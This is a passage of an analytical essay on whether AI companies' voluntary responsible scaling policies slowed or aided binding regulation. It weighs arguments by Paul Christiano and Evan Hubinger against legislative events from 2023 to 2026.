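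Campos gave a more specific estimate, but with little evidence. He wrote that some forecasters and safety researchers he had asked put the yearly chance of extinction from a model at Anthropic's third safety level above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. Anthropic has used that level of protection for public models since May 2025. The lack of a catastrophe since then is only weak evidence against these estimates, because even at 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through those nineteen months safely would have been 92 percent.

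Defenders can object that holding back one careful company might not slow AI. If Anthropic had raised less money, a competitor might have built equally capable models with weaker safeguards. In that case the framework would lower the harm per unit without adding to growth. But a leading company may also push its competitors to move faster, and no historical case can show which effect is larger.

### What stricter options were attainable

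In the six historical cases, a stricter option was realistic mainly where a halt was already in force, as it was for recombinant DNA in 1975 and for federal funding of some gain-of-function research from 2014. The Senate would probably have rejected a full test ban in 1963, and no legislature was close to banning cigarettes. AI in 2023 looks more like the test ban and cigarette cases. That March, an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the leading companies did not pause. The first framework, which Anthropic published that September, therefore did not replace a halt.

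California came closer to a binding law in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic would not support the state's AI safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. The legislature passed the weaker version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he would very likely have vetoed a stronger one too. Critics may still fault Anthropic's lobbying, but a company can lobby against a bill whether or not it has a safety framework.

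Stricter measures were much more realistic by 2026. The US government restricted a leading model, Anthropic's Fable 5, within days of its release on June 9, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The restrictions lasted only about two weeks, and *AISN #76* reports that the government had lifted them by June 30.

Support for slowing down also grew within the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By mid-September, chief executives were calling for one too (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the November midterm elections favored candidates who backed AI regulation.

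These events support the critics less than they might seem to. Stricter rules became more attainable while a dozen companies had frameworks, which we would not expect if the frameworks had satisfied everyone. The frameworks might still have slowed the change. Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad model such a process in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, where the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. AI improves so fast that a delay of two or three years could matter a great deal. But nobody has shown that governments would have acted earlier without the frameworks.

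### Christiano's claim that frameworks help regulation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped refine and promote responsible scaling policies, argued in 2023 that the policies would make effective regulation more likely. His three main premises are that they give officials concrete practices to copy and improve, that they legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary, and that the most likely alternative was less action.

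Christiano accepted much of the critics' argument. He wrote that voluntary policies could not replace regulation and that a well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold but agreed that people could reasonably object to calling a remaining 1 percent chance of extinction "responsible". He would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

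Christiano wrote that frameworks could legitimize strong precautions, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics fear. Both effects are possible at once. If a company announces that its next model might help someone make a biological weapon, a legislator can propose safeguards without sounding alarmist, but the same announcement may persuade an investor that the company has the problem under control.

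The record since 2023 supports Christiano's first premise fairly well. California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks, so a voluntary practice has become law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in California's law when doing so was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version. But the states copied only the duties to publish and report, and did not require anyone to stop training a dangerous model. A law based on existing practice can easily leave out whatever companies are unwilling to do.

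Such a law could also block a stricter one. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz describes it as stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He does not consider it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei acknowledged that the company could have handled the bill better. If Congress had passed it, frameworks would have led to regulation, as Christiano predicted, but the federal law might have been weaker than the state laws it replaced.

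It is also hard to know how much frameworks contributed to the recent support for regulation. Fortune reports that a series of incidents had alarmed researchers within the companies, and one employee's resignation brought wide public attention to the risk of extinction. Either could have built support for new laws even if no company had published a framework. The frameworks probably had more influence on what the laws contain than on whether legislators passed any.

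### Hubinger's claim that frameworks are pauses with conditions

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it. He concluded that they should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition as a rule. He thought a permanent stop was unrealistic at the time.

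He described one way this could go well, without predicting that it would:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets.
2. Governments turn these promises into binding rules.
3. Researchers learn to understand a model's inner workings well enough to tell whether it is safe.
4. Governments require that understanding for any model that might be able to take control from humans, and companies that cannot provide it have to stop scaling.

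Anthropic partly reversed the first step when it dropped its pledge to pause. Hubinger's reasoning helps explain why. He expected companies to accept strict conditions for future models because giving up future value is easier than giving up present value. By the same logic, a company will be tempted to drop such a condition once those models are nearly ready to train.

Governments have only begun the second step, since most of the new laws require disclosure. Hubinger was also too optimistic about testing. He thought careful engineering could make tests of dangerous abilities reliable, but Anthropic's biological tests later gave ambiguous results. A condition for pausing is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether a model has met it.

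In early 2025 a reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", although policies enforced through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government regulation was already the second step in his plan. That is a fair defense of the plan as a whole, but it also means that the voluntary policies alone were never the pause in his title.

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's later delay are some evidence for the voluntary version. Fortune attributes both companies' steps toward pausing partly to growing concern about the risks, so the written conditions were probably one cause among several. A company that sets its own conditions also decides when to resume, and the competition that made it reluctant to pause gives it a reason to resume early.

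Hubinger's route from voluntary promises to law has another weakness. He expected governments to act readily once about 80 percent of companies had committed to safety standards and the rest were "charging ahead recklessly". The environmental experiments suggest that he may be right at 80 percent, because a few holdouts make the need for a law obvious. But if the holdouts adopted voluntary frameworks too, support for the law might fall just as the whole industry became willing to accept it. This gives advocates of regulation a reason to press for it before every company has signed up.

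### The argument that survives

The critics' weakest premise is that something stricter was attainable, because in 2023 nobody with the power to halt AI development was close to using it. Without that premise, the precedents can show only that frameworks might help AI grow, which would also be true of many useful safety rules. The defenders' weakest premise is that a company will keep an expensive promise it is free to rewrite.

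A narrower argument avoids the critics' main problem. Suppose legislators are ready to impose a binding limit on AI development but decide against it because companies have frameworks, or because a new law turns those frameworks into disclosure rules. The frameworks would then allow development that the limit would have prevented, and they would make matters worse unless the benefits of that development justified the extra risk.

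This argument has little bearing on 2023, but it could apply to decisions that governments make from now on. It is also testable, because legislators usually explain their votes. The best evidence would be a legislator or regulator who had supported a binding limit and then cited a company's framework as the reason for dropping it. Neither Campos nor the November statement names such a person.
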